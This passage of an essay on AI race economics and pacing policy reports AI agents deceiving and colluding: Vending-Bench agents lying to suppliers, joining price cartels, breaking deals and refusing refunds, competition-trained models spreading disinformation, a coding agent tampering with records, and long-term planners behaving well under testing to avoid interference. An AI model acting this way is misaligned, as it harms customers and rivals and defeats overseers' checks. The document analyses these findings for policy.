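The first race model gives teams their capability for free. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make them buy it, and ask whether a government could make a race safer by changing the price of computing power. A firm buys an amount $X_p$ of computing power for performance and $X_s$ for safety, which give it

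$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here $p$ is performance and $s$ is the odds that the firm doesn't cause a disaster. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how productive the computing power is. The safety tax $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and a firm quadruples both kinds of spending. Its odds of avoiding disaster halve if $\theta$ is 2, but rise by 41 per cent if $\theta$ is 0.5. Making computing power more expensive for identical competitors therefore makes them safer only when the safety tax, $\theta$, is greater than $\alpha/\beta$. A levy on chips would help if agents become much harder to keep predictable as they improve. Otherwise it would do harm, because firms would cut safety spending along with the rest.

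A government could instead subsidise one firm. In the model, a large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because nobody can compete with the favoured firm and it is free to be careful. A small subsidy can increase the risk. Even helping a firm that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety, so backing the most careful company isn't a reliable policy.

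Jensen and colleagues also cite later work that softens the warning about information, finding that publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

### One laboratory's restraint and a common rule

How much would a common rule achieve that a single careful company couldn't? The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. For $N$ racing laboratories and for an industry under one rule, the amounts required are

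$$\text{racing: } Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi \qquad\qquad \text{common rule: } r$$

The discount rate $r$ measures impatience, $\pi$ is the share of the total value at stake that goes to the winner, and $\kappa$ measures how much a month's lead improves a laboratory's odds of winning. The racing threshold is higher because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and because it can take the prize from the others by arriving sooner. In Gan's main scenario with three laboratories, a racing laboratory accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points under a common rule.

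| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One slows to the common-rule pace, two respond | 0.06% and 35% | about 20 for the two | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Restraint by one laboratory achieves only 27 per cent of what the same restraint achieves when it binds everyone. These figures describe scenarios, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent starting chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. If the starting chance is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a much smaller gain. The best common rule also comes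 close to stopping research. The 12-month version is closer to what governments might accept, and it removes 28 of the 69 percentage points that the best rule removes.

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the common-rule pace without the rule if each published every capability finding immediately, because there would be no lead to race for. This is compatible with the warning by Armstrong and colleagues, since knowing that a rival is close is different from having everything the rival has. In practice companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would receive the findings too.

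The model is about the speed of research, not how far ahead agents plan. A slower industry would give people more time to learn to predict each generation of agents, but it could still build agents that are just as far-sighted.

### Banning the most capable long-term planners

In 2024 Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues argued in Science that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, meaning systems designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long time horizon. Such an agent has a reason to stop people from interfering with it, and a capable one may behave well while people test it. Cohen and colleagues therefore wanted governments to act before anyone builds one, by strictly controlling the resources needed to build one.

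The companies that could have built the best planners would lose the most from such a ban. Regulators would mainly have to watch for large concentrations of computing power, which are hard to hide. But turning a model that forecasts events into an agent that plans for them may take only a little extra training. If so, a company could do most of the training legally and then do the forbidden part with little computing power. The ban would also leave most commercial competition unaffected. An agent that plans a year of steel purchases has a long horizon, but it would probably fall well below any threshold meant for systems that could escape human control.

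### Charging firms for the harm

Liability law doesn't require firms to agree about design. In the earlier steel example, the predictable agent stayed more profitable as long as firms paid for at least about 23 per cent of the damage their agents did. A law that made every firm in the market pay for that damage would have the same effect as a common limit, but each firm could still decide how much foresight was worth the risk.

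Under ordinary negligence law, a firm is usually liable only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, which could favour a firm whose agent nobody can predict. Strict liability, under which a firm pays whether or not it was at fault, removes that advantage. It also means that courts need only establish what harm the agent caused, without having to measure foresight.

But a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose a firm worth 100 million euros runs an agent with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of doing 10 billion euros of damage. The expected damage is 10 million euros a year, but the firm can expect to pay at most 100,000 euros, or 1 per cent of that. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could price the risk. The cause is also hard to prove when an agent's plan harms a supplier through a year of orders that each look normal. A firm could make this harder by deleting its agent's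 logs, unless the law required it to keep them and courts held missing logs against it.

### Testing before release

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test the most capable models from across the industry. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that other AI leaders endorsed the idea and that the White House was planning to vet such models before wide release.

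The test would delay developers' sales, but a delay of the same length for everyone would do little to change their relative positions. An outsider could easily spot a company that skipped the test, because releases are public. It would be harder to establish that a model that passed is predictable. A test lasting a few weeks can't cover a plan that takes a year, and good behaviour in familiar conditions doesn't show what an agent will do in new ones. Companies can also use an unreleased model internally, which a pre-release test wouldn't cover.

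A company may also be reluctant to look for dangers if finding one means stopping while its rivals continue. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause related work too, so the company that finds the problem doesn't fall behind. However, every company would have an interest in lenient tests, since a rival's failure could stop its own research.

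### From a statement to a speed limit

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, has 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. The statement commits nobody to a limit, so it requires no sacrifice and nobody can violate it.

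The signatories also disagree about what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google said deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government stepped in.

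In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had also signed, proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

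The plan relies mainly on evaluators to deal with cheating. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. With this access, an evaluator could see which behaviour the training rewards and over what time horizon. The main burdens on the company are staff time and the risk that its secrets leak. But evaluators can't check whether a company is complying with a limit until one is set, and the plan's first step doesn't set one.

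Amodei came closer to setting one on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and slower development of frontier AI. The speed limit could require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

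If a company finishes a new model every 120 days, a 90-day wait leaves each model only 30 days to help build the next. The companies that rely most on AI for their research would lose the most. Evaluators could check compliance using dates and usage logs, which is much easier than judging whether an agent is predictable. If the law exempted safety work, a company could still cheat by describing capability research as safety research. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period has such an exemption, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

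### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Companies pay for the audits but don't have to publish what the auditors find.

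Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up. The accord could still reduce the danger. If audits led every laboratory in the model to raise its spending on safety from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, even though the laboratories would race faster. The same spending under a common rule on research would cut the chance to about 4 per cent. Gan's model doesn't cover how well the audits work.

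The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Axios reported that they would hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. Talking doesn't require either country to limit its capabilities, so there is no limit for the other to verify. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, though, anything that reduces enmity makes both sides more willing to spend on safety. A hotline might reduce enmity if each side used it to report its own failures and the other didn't exploit them.

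### Why foresight is hard to verify

Inspectors can count chips, the electricity use of large data centres is hard to hide, and the dates of public releases are known. An agent's foresight leaves no comparable trace, because the same language model can plan for an afternoon or a year depending on its instructions.

Inspectors also cannot infer how far ahead an agent plans from the length of the tasks it completes. An agent might finish a week of human work by taking one obvious step after another, or it might make a single purchase in March based on a forecast for October. Inspectors would have to limit something they can observe instead.

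| What a rule limits | What inspectors can check | How a firm could comply and still delegate foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Training horizon | Reward code and training records | Reward each step by a forecast of its later results |
| Permitted run length | Start and stop times in logs | Save notes for the next run to continue from |
| Tool access | Permissions, payments and contracts | Have staff carry out the agent's plans without checking them |
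| Computing power | Chips and electricity | Retrain an existing model cheaply |
| Release date | Public announcements | Keep using the agent inside the firm |

A rule on the training horizon comes closest to the target. Suppose steel buyers agree to train their agents only on rewards that arrive within a week. The bold firm could use another model to predict how each order will affect its profits over the year, and give its agent that prediction as an immediate reward. The agent would learn to plan for the year even though every reward arrived within a week. DeepMind's loan experiment had a similar problem when basing approval on results brought back the forbidden use of nationality. Inspectors would therefore have to examine how the firm produces its rewards as well as when the agent receives them.

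A limit on run length is easier to check but also easier to evade. An agent limited to 24-hour runs can write down its plan at the end of each one, so 365 runs can follow one strategy. To prevent this, the rule would have to restrict what passes from one run to the next, which would also make the agent worse at ordinary work. For example, an agent with no record of yesterday's delivery can't follow up on it today.

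Restricting agents' tools doesn't reduce their foresight, but it makes the consequences of that foresight easier to predict. The steel buyers could agree that no agent may sign a contract longer than 90 days without a named person's approval. Each supplier has its own copy of the contract, so an inspector needn't rely on the buyer's records. The bold firm's agent could still plan a year ahead, but the firm would know in advance that the agent couldn't sign a contract longer than 90 days on its own. Approval can become a formality, as the table's third row suggests, but at least a named person has to give it. Rivals are more likely to agree on limits of this kind than on how far ahead their agents may think.

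### Whether rivals would keep to a slowdown

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin says AI companies seem to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slower pace. A company could therefore lose investors by keeping an agreement, even if no rival broke it.

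Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can coexist with safety. But according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. Boeing did this under an established regulator, and AI companies would start with much less supervision.

Google's conduct shows why an endorsement isn't enough. Its leaders supported a slower pace in September, but Freedom Bunker reports that the company released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. That may have been consistent with what they had supported, since nobody had said how many releases were too many. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, backed Amodei's call but thought research was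 unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did only that, the most far-sighted agents would keep improving inside the companies, where outsiders have the least chance to learn how they behave.

American companies also can't agree on the missing numbers among themselves without legal risk. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as a conspiracy between competitors to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. The concern is reasonable, because two steel buyers who agreed to hold back their agents would face less pressure to cut costs, and their customers might pay more. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't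 claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support. Trump has refused to slow AI down for fear of losing ground to China, and CBS News reported in September that he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

China also has reasons for suspicion. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described an earlier essay of his as Cold War logic because in it he envisaged democracies cooperating behind export controls. A Chinese official could see pacing as an offer that would keep China behind. The race model suggests that export controls have opposing effects on safety. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so controls that doubled both the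 American lead and enmity would leave American companies no more careful than before.

### Who gains from the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules aimed at laboratories with large legal teams would let those laboratories write the rules and keep others out. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could shut it down. The race models give his first objection some support, since fewer teams usually means less danger, and the most reliable subsidy in the model by Jensen and colleagues leaves one firm without effective competitors. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare small companies at first, but they would have to comply in full just as they began to catch up.

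Anthropic's proposals have added to the suspicion. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden a good deal of state law. The critic Nathan Calvin argued that the draft would make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei responded by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for export controls.

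Other critics think the proposed limits are too weak. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would be simpler to state than a speed limit, but a government would still have to decide which systems the ban covered, and do so before anyone built them.

Amodei's five principles were still an outline for legislation at the end of November. According to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, Anthropic was preparing for Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027. A Democratic Congress could pass a bill setting a binding limit on American companies, but the bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

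## Does the more far-sighted competitor win?

A firm that limits its AI agents' foresight loses customers only if foresight would have won them. People who expect competition to decide how far-sighted AI agents become assume that it would, and so do most people who want rivals to agree on limits. Game theory supports this assumption in some markets but not in others. In experiments with competing AI agents, some earn far more than others, though the difference may have little to do with how far ahead each one looks.

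### Two firms that share a market

Fershtman and Judd's two manufacturers were in a Cournot market, where each firm chooses how much of the same product to make. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta, 2018) models two such firms that take turns choosing their output, and varies how many turns ahead they look. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. A firm that makes $q$ while its rival makes $q'$ then earns $q(1-q-q')$ per turn.

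A firm that looks only at the current turn earns most by making $(1-q')/2$. A firm that looks two turns ahead also counts the next turn, when it expects its rival to respond in that short-sighted way. It maximises

$$q(1-q-q') + q\left(1-q-\frac{1-q}{2}\right)$$

and therefore makes $\frac{1}{2}-\frac{q'}{3}$. For a firm that looks many turns ahead, Mirrokni and colleagues calculate an output of about $0.479-0.296q'$. They don't list the profits of firms with unequal foresight in this version of the game, but solving the two firms' rules together gives them. Each row of the table shows what a firm earns per turn against three kinds of rival.

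| The firm looks ahead | Rival looks one turn ahead | Rival looks two turns ahead | Rival looks many turns ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 0.111 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Two turns | 0.120 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Many turns | 0.119 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma, because a short-sighted firm would earn more by looking ahead whatever its rival does, but both earn less if both look ahead than if neither does. A far-sighted firm produces more because it expects a short-sighted rival to cut back in response. It earns 0.119, and the rival earns 0.093. If both firms look many turns ahead, both produce more than they would if they were short-sighted, and each earns 0.096 instead of 0.111.

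Customers gain when both firms look far ahead, because the price falls from 0.33 to 0.26. If the firms agreed to stay short-sighted, customers would pay 28 per cent more, so the antitrust objection to pacing agreements would apply here too.

But nearly all the benefit to a firm comes from looking two turns ahead instead of one. A firm that looks two turns ahead earns slightly more than a rival that looks many turns ahead (0.096 versus 0.094). It wrongly expects the rival to respond short-sightedly, so it produces more, and the rival produces a little less. The model therefore supports the idea that competition pushes firms toward some foresight, but not toward ever more of it.

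The firms in the model never learn from their wrong predictions, which weakens even this conclusion. When both firms look two turns ahead, each produces 0.375 and expects the other to cut back to about 0.31. Neither ever does, but both keep expecting it. Real firms would notice the mistake after a few turns.

The two firms could also use foresight to keep a deal. If each produced only 0.25, each would earn 0.125 and customers would pay 0.50. Suppose the firms set their output at the same time each month, and each responds to cheating by returning permanently to short-sighted competition. A firm that cheats earns 0.141 that month and 0.111 a month from then on, which is worse than keeping the deal if its discount factor is above about 0.53. Patient agents could therefore make both firms richer at their customers' expense. Whether foresight lowers or raises prices depends on whether the agents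 use it to outmanoeuvre each other or to cooperate.

### How the game changes the value of foresight

Results from one market don't carry over easily to another. In the search advert auctions that Mirrokni and colleagues studied, bidders who looked two steps ahead always reached a reasonably efficient result, while short-sighted bidders could reach an arbitrarily inefficient one. In a game where players share the cost of a network, each extra step of foresight reduced the worst-case waste.

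In another of their games, foresight helps the players slightly but greatly reduces the total value. Two players each choose B, T or G. If both choose G, they create a total value of, say, 1,000, and each gets 5. Short-sighted players both end up choosing G. A player who looks two moves ahead predicts her rival's reply and finds that she will get 6 from B, 5 from G and 4 from T. Both players then choose B, each gets 6, and the total value is 12. A firm that cared only about its own earnings would want the more far-sighted agent here, however much everyone else lost.

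Extra foresight may also bring a player no benefit. The economist Philippe Jehiel studied players who repeatedly take turns choosing from the same set of moves and correctly forecast a limited number of moves ahead. According to *Bounded rationality in a dynamic alternate game* (Espinosa-Avila and Hernández-Quiroz, 2013), forecasting further ahead doesn't improve a player's result in such a game because the game is cyclic.

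They argue that dominoes is different, since each tile played removes options and the game must end. In their example, two players have three tiles each, and the first can look only one level ahead at the start. She plays the double two because it is her heaviest tile, and so misses a line of play that starts with the double blank and could win her 3 points. Routine reorders of steel are more like Jehiel's game, while signing up the only spare supplier before a shortage is more like dominoes, because the chance won't come again. The bold firm's year-long planning should help most in that second kind of decision.

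### A long horizon needs an accurate model

The players discussed so far knew the rules of their game, but a purchasing agent has to learn how its market works from limited data. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis (2015) asked how far ahead an agent should plan under those conditions.

Suppose a firm cares about an effective horizon of $H$ days and its agent plans over a shorter horizon of $h$ days, both calculated as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the agent loses compared with the best possible plan. Written in terms of the two horizons, it is

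$$\text{loss} \le R\left[(H-h) + 2\varepsilon h^2\right]$$

where $R$ is the largest reward available per day and $\varepsilon$ measures how far wrong the agent's model may be. The term $H-h$ is the cost of ignoring distant rewards. The other term is the cost of believing a faulty model, and it grows with the square of the horizon. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the limit is lowest when $h = 1/(4\varepsilon)$, or at $H$ if that is shorter.

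Because $\varepsilon$ shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, an agent needs four times the data to double this horizon. The table assumes the firm cares about a full year.

| Model error $\varepsilon$ | Horizon with the lowest limit on loss | Data needed, compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 days | 1 |
| 0.005 | 50 days | 4 times |
| 0.0025 | 100 days | 16 times |
| 0.000685 | 365 days | 213 times |

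These horizons minimise an upper bound on the loss rather than the loss itself, so they only illustrate the pattern. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in agents' actual results on small, randomly generated decision problems. Agents with little data did best with short horizons, and the best horizon lengthened as the data grew.

A far-sighted agent can lose for much the same reason that statistical models overfit. If it compares many long plans, it will find some that look good only because its model is wrong. Suppose the bold firm's agent has two years of records from a calm market. The plan it ranks highest for the coming year may be the one that exploits the largest error in its forecasts. The cautious firm could then buy steel more cheaply just by reordering when stock runs low.

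This advantage may not last, because the limit here eases as firms collect more data, unlike the limit in Barak and Edelman's argument from chaos, which better data can barely change. It also eases unevenly, because a large steel buyer with thousands of past orders can make better use of a far-sighted agent than a small buyer can. In DeepMind's MONA grid, though, a poor overseer made a longer horizon useful, so a firm with weak staff and weak data would be pushed toward a far-sighted agent by its staff and away from one by its data.

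An agent that has an accurate model of its environment won't necessarily use it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine AI models that handle both images and text try out actions in a simulator before acting. In tasks such as Sokoban and controlling a robot arm, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so an agent could see exactly what a move would do before making it.

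Most of the models nevertheless did slightly worse on average with the simulator than without it, though OpenAI's GPT-5 family was an exception. Across all the tasks, which included questions about pictures, some models used simulation in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. When models did use it, they often misread the result or failed to act on it. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly lacked the judgement to decide when to simulate and how to interpret the result.

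The models tested are no longer the strongest, and later ones may use a simulator better. But a firm could still pay for foresight and gain little, because the agent has to forecast accurately, recognise which forecasts matter and change its decision accordingly. If it fails at any of these steps, the firm pays more and its orders are no better.

### How much foresight survives selection

Evolutionary game theory models how successful strategies spread through a population, as when firms copy whichever agents have earned the most. Its results give mixed support to the idea that foresight will spread.

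The case for a race is clearest in a prisoner's dilemma that both players know will last ten rounds. In each round, both players get 1 point if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Two players who always cooperate score 10 each. If one of them looks ahead and defects in the last round, that player scores 10.5 and the other scores 9. Once everyone defects in the last round, a player gains by defecting in round nine, and so on back to the start. When everyone defects from the first round, each player scores 2.

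In *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Lindgren and Verendel (2013) tested whether selection favors strategies that look further ahead. It did when every strategy cooperated up to some round and then defected, provided that new strategies appeared rarely enough. Each strategy that looked one step further ahead beat the one before it, and payoffs fell across the whole population.

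The result changed when Lindgren and Verendel added two less rigid kinds of player. "Convincers" cooperate for the first two rounds whatever happens, and "followers" start by defecting but respond to an offer of cooperation. For many combinations of payoffs, the mix of strategies in the population then kept cycling and never settled. Lindgren and Verendel chose which strategies to include from the roughly $10^{308}$ possible in a ten-round game, so the race to the bottom is only one possible outcome.

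Short foresight can also survive permanently. In Yuval Heller's *Three Steps Ahead* (2015), two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma without knowing when it will end. Each chooses how many rounds in advance it will find out, and may see the other's choice. A player who gets only one round's notice can't plan to cheat any earlier, so a partner who knows this can cooperate with it for longer. A player who gets three rounds' notice can cheat sooner, but partners trust it less.

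Heller shows that players who look one step ahead can stably coexist with players who look three steps ahead, and that this is the only stable mix in which everyone cooperates early on. The proof requires that the chance of seeing how far ahead the other player looks is not too close to 0 or 1. Short foresight works here much like Schelling's known rule, and outsiders won't trust either one unless they can check it. A firm's suppliers usually can't check how far ahead it looks, so the coexistence result has little bearing on steel buyers.

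In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), selection kept reasoning shallow for a different reason. The study used the centipede game, in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player either ends the game and takes the larger share of a pot, or passes. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles at every step. Perfectly rational, selfish players reason backwards from the end and stop at once, so they share 0.5 when a few passes would have given them many times as much.

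Players in the model reasoned about each other (for example, "she will stop at the last move, so I should stop just before") and differed in how many steps of this reasoning they performed. They could make an error at each step, and the researchers set the error rate by fitting the model to experiments with people. The rate was about 0.19 for one experiment and 0.06 for another. At 0.19, strong selection left only players who reasoned one step deep. At 0.06, players who reasoned two steps deep were the most common, making up 60 to 68 per cent of the population. Deeper reasoners disappeared as selection grew stronger, and the perfectly rational strategy never took over.

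Deep reasoning failed in the model because its errors compounded, not because players were penalized for thinking. If each step were right 81 per cent of the time, a chain of five would be right only 35 per cent of the time. The survivors' mistakes were also biased towards holding out for later, larger payoffs, which worked because their partners were holding out too. In one version of the model, 60 per cent of players reasoned one step ahead with this bias, and the other 40 per cent aimed for the largest payoff without considering their partner.

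This is evidence against the idea that selection always favours the deepest thinker. But the result depends on the pot growing quickly and on players making errors as often as people do. When the error rate fell from 0.19 to 0.06, the most successful players reasoned one step further. AI developers compete to reduce this kind of error. Jiang and colleagues' formula also implies that as agents become more accurate, foresight that used to lose money becomes profitable. A firm that did well with a simple agent this year therefore can't count on doing so with next year's technology.

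### Vending machines in competition

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, provides some of the best evidence of what happens when such agents compete. In its original simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), an agent ran a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or went into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly connected to when the model's working memory filled up.

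Agents now do much better in a more demanding version of the test. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with 500 dollars, runs the business for a simulated year, and is scored on its final bank balance. The additions include adversarial suppliers, according to the research group Epoch AI's results page, *Vending-Bench 2*. xAI's Grok 4.3 finished with 35 dollars on average, while its successor, Grok 4.7, finished with 10,537.

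In the Arena version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location and compete for customers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three models released in September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, with an average balance of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. If the three were equally good, one of them would still win at least three of four games about a third of the time. But GPT-6 Sol also earned more than the other two when each ran the business alone, which makes its lead more convincing.

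| Model | Average balance when running alone | Conduct according to Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
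| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

The most profitable model in the table never lied, so dishonesty isn't necessary for success. Similarly, in an earlier Arena round in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That account relies on a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had an obvious interest in the comparison.

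Still, individual lies did save money. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. This wasn't a memory error, because Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The lie also took very little foresight, since the agent only had to anticipate one reply to one email. An agent that planned no further than the end of the week could have done the same.

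The price agreements in the July round required more planning, and the agents handled them badly. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, not to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle for less than $2.15. GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to nothing overnight. When Opus matched the cut the next day, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the organisers to fine or disqualify Opus. Over the round, Opus broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi one.

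A patient agent in the Cournot market would have kept the deal if it expected cheating to end the deal for good. Here the only punishment was a matching price cut, which reduced the margin from 65 cents to 64. Cheating won GPT-5.6 Sol its rival's water sales for a night, so it may have been the better plan. The organisers accepted complaints but never acted on them, which made cheating even safer. These agents were responding to weak penalties and might have behaved differently if a broken promise had cost them a month's sales.

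### What the Arena leaves unexplained

The final balances don't show whether GPT-6 Sol won because it planned further ahead. Every agent had the same simulated year to run its business, and models differ in how well they negotiate, how reliably they restock and how willing they are to cheat. An agent that refilled the machine every morning and never forgot a delivery would do well without planning beyond the next few days. Most failures in the original test were lapses in this kind of routine work.

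A simulated year costs about 104 dollars in computing fees with GPT-6 Sol and 810 with GPT-6 Astra. After these fees, Astra's lead shrinks from 1,087 dollars to 381. A slightly worse agent that costs an eighth as much may spread faster than a better one, particularly among firms with small orders.

To isolate the effect of foresight, a researcher could enter the same model in the Arena twice, once with instructions and notes that cover only the coming week and once with freedom to plan for the year. People could also try to predict both agents' orders. This experiment would measure the predictability tax directly, whereas the existing rounds compare models that differ in many ways.

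The Arena provides some evidence that a model's conduct may not predict its successor's. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had behaved honestly, but GPT-6 Sol became the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Claude Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. An owner who upgraded either company's model expecting the same conduct would have been wrong, although the change in Claude was an improvement.

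A simulation can show that an agent will sometimes invent a quote to make money, but not how often it would do so where suppliers share information and sue. Inc. Russia reports that the models identified the setting as a simulation, and that the researchers see the test more as a source of individual observations than as a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think the simulated setting makes the misconduct harmless. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, and that nobody has established that current models can.

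### Training models to win an audience

Andon Labs tests finished models, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when developers use competition to train models. They had language models write competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose between the versions, and El and Zou then trained the models on those preferences.

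The models became more persuasive and less honest, even though they had instructions to stay truthful. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. In the election task, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent.

If firms adopted such models for sales, the kind of selection Hendrycks describes would make truthfulness a less dependable limit on agents. But short-sighted training was enough to produce agents that broke their instructions. The audience judged each message as soon as it appeared, and the training rewarded nothing that happened later.

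A longer horizon might even have discouraged deception, because customers who discover they were deceived may buy nothing next year. But a model rewarded for next year's sales might learn only to avoid discovery, like the coding agent that tampers with its records. The simulated audiences had no chance to react later to being deceived, and they were language models, so the percentages may not hold for people.

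### Businesses with real customers

Real customers have been harder to win. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The fifteen businesses on its page include a printer of funeral programmes and a translation service. Together they had made 12 sales, and each had lost between $18 and $503.

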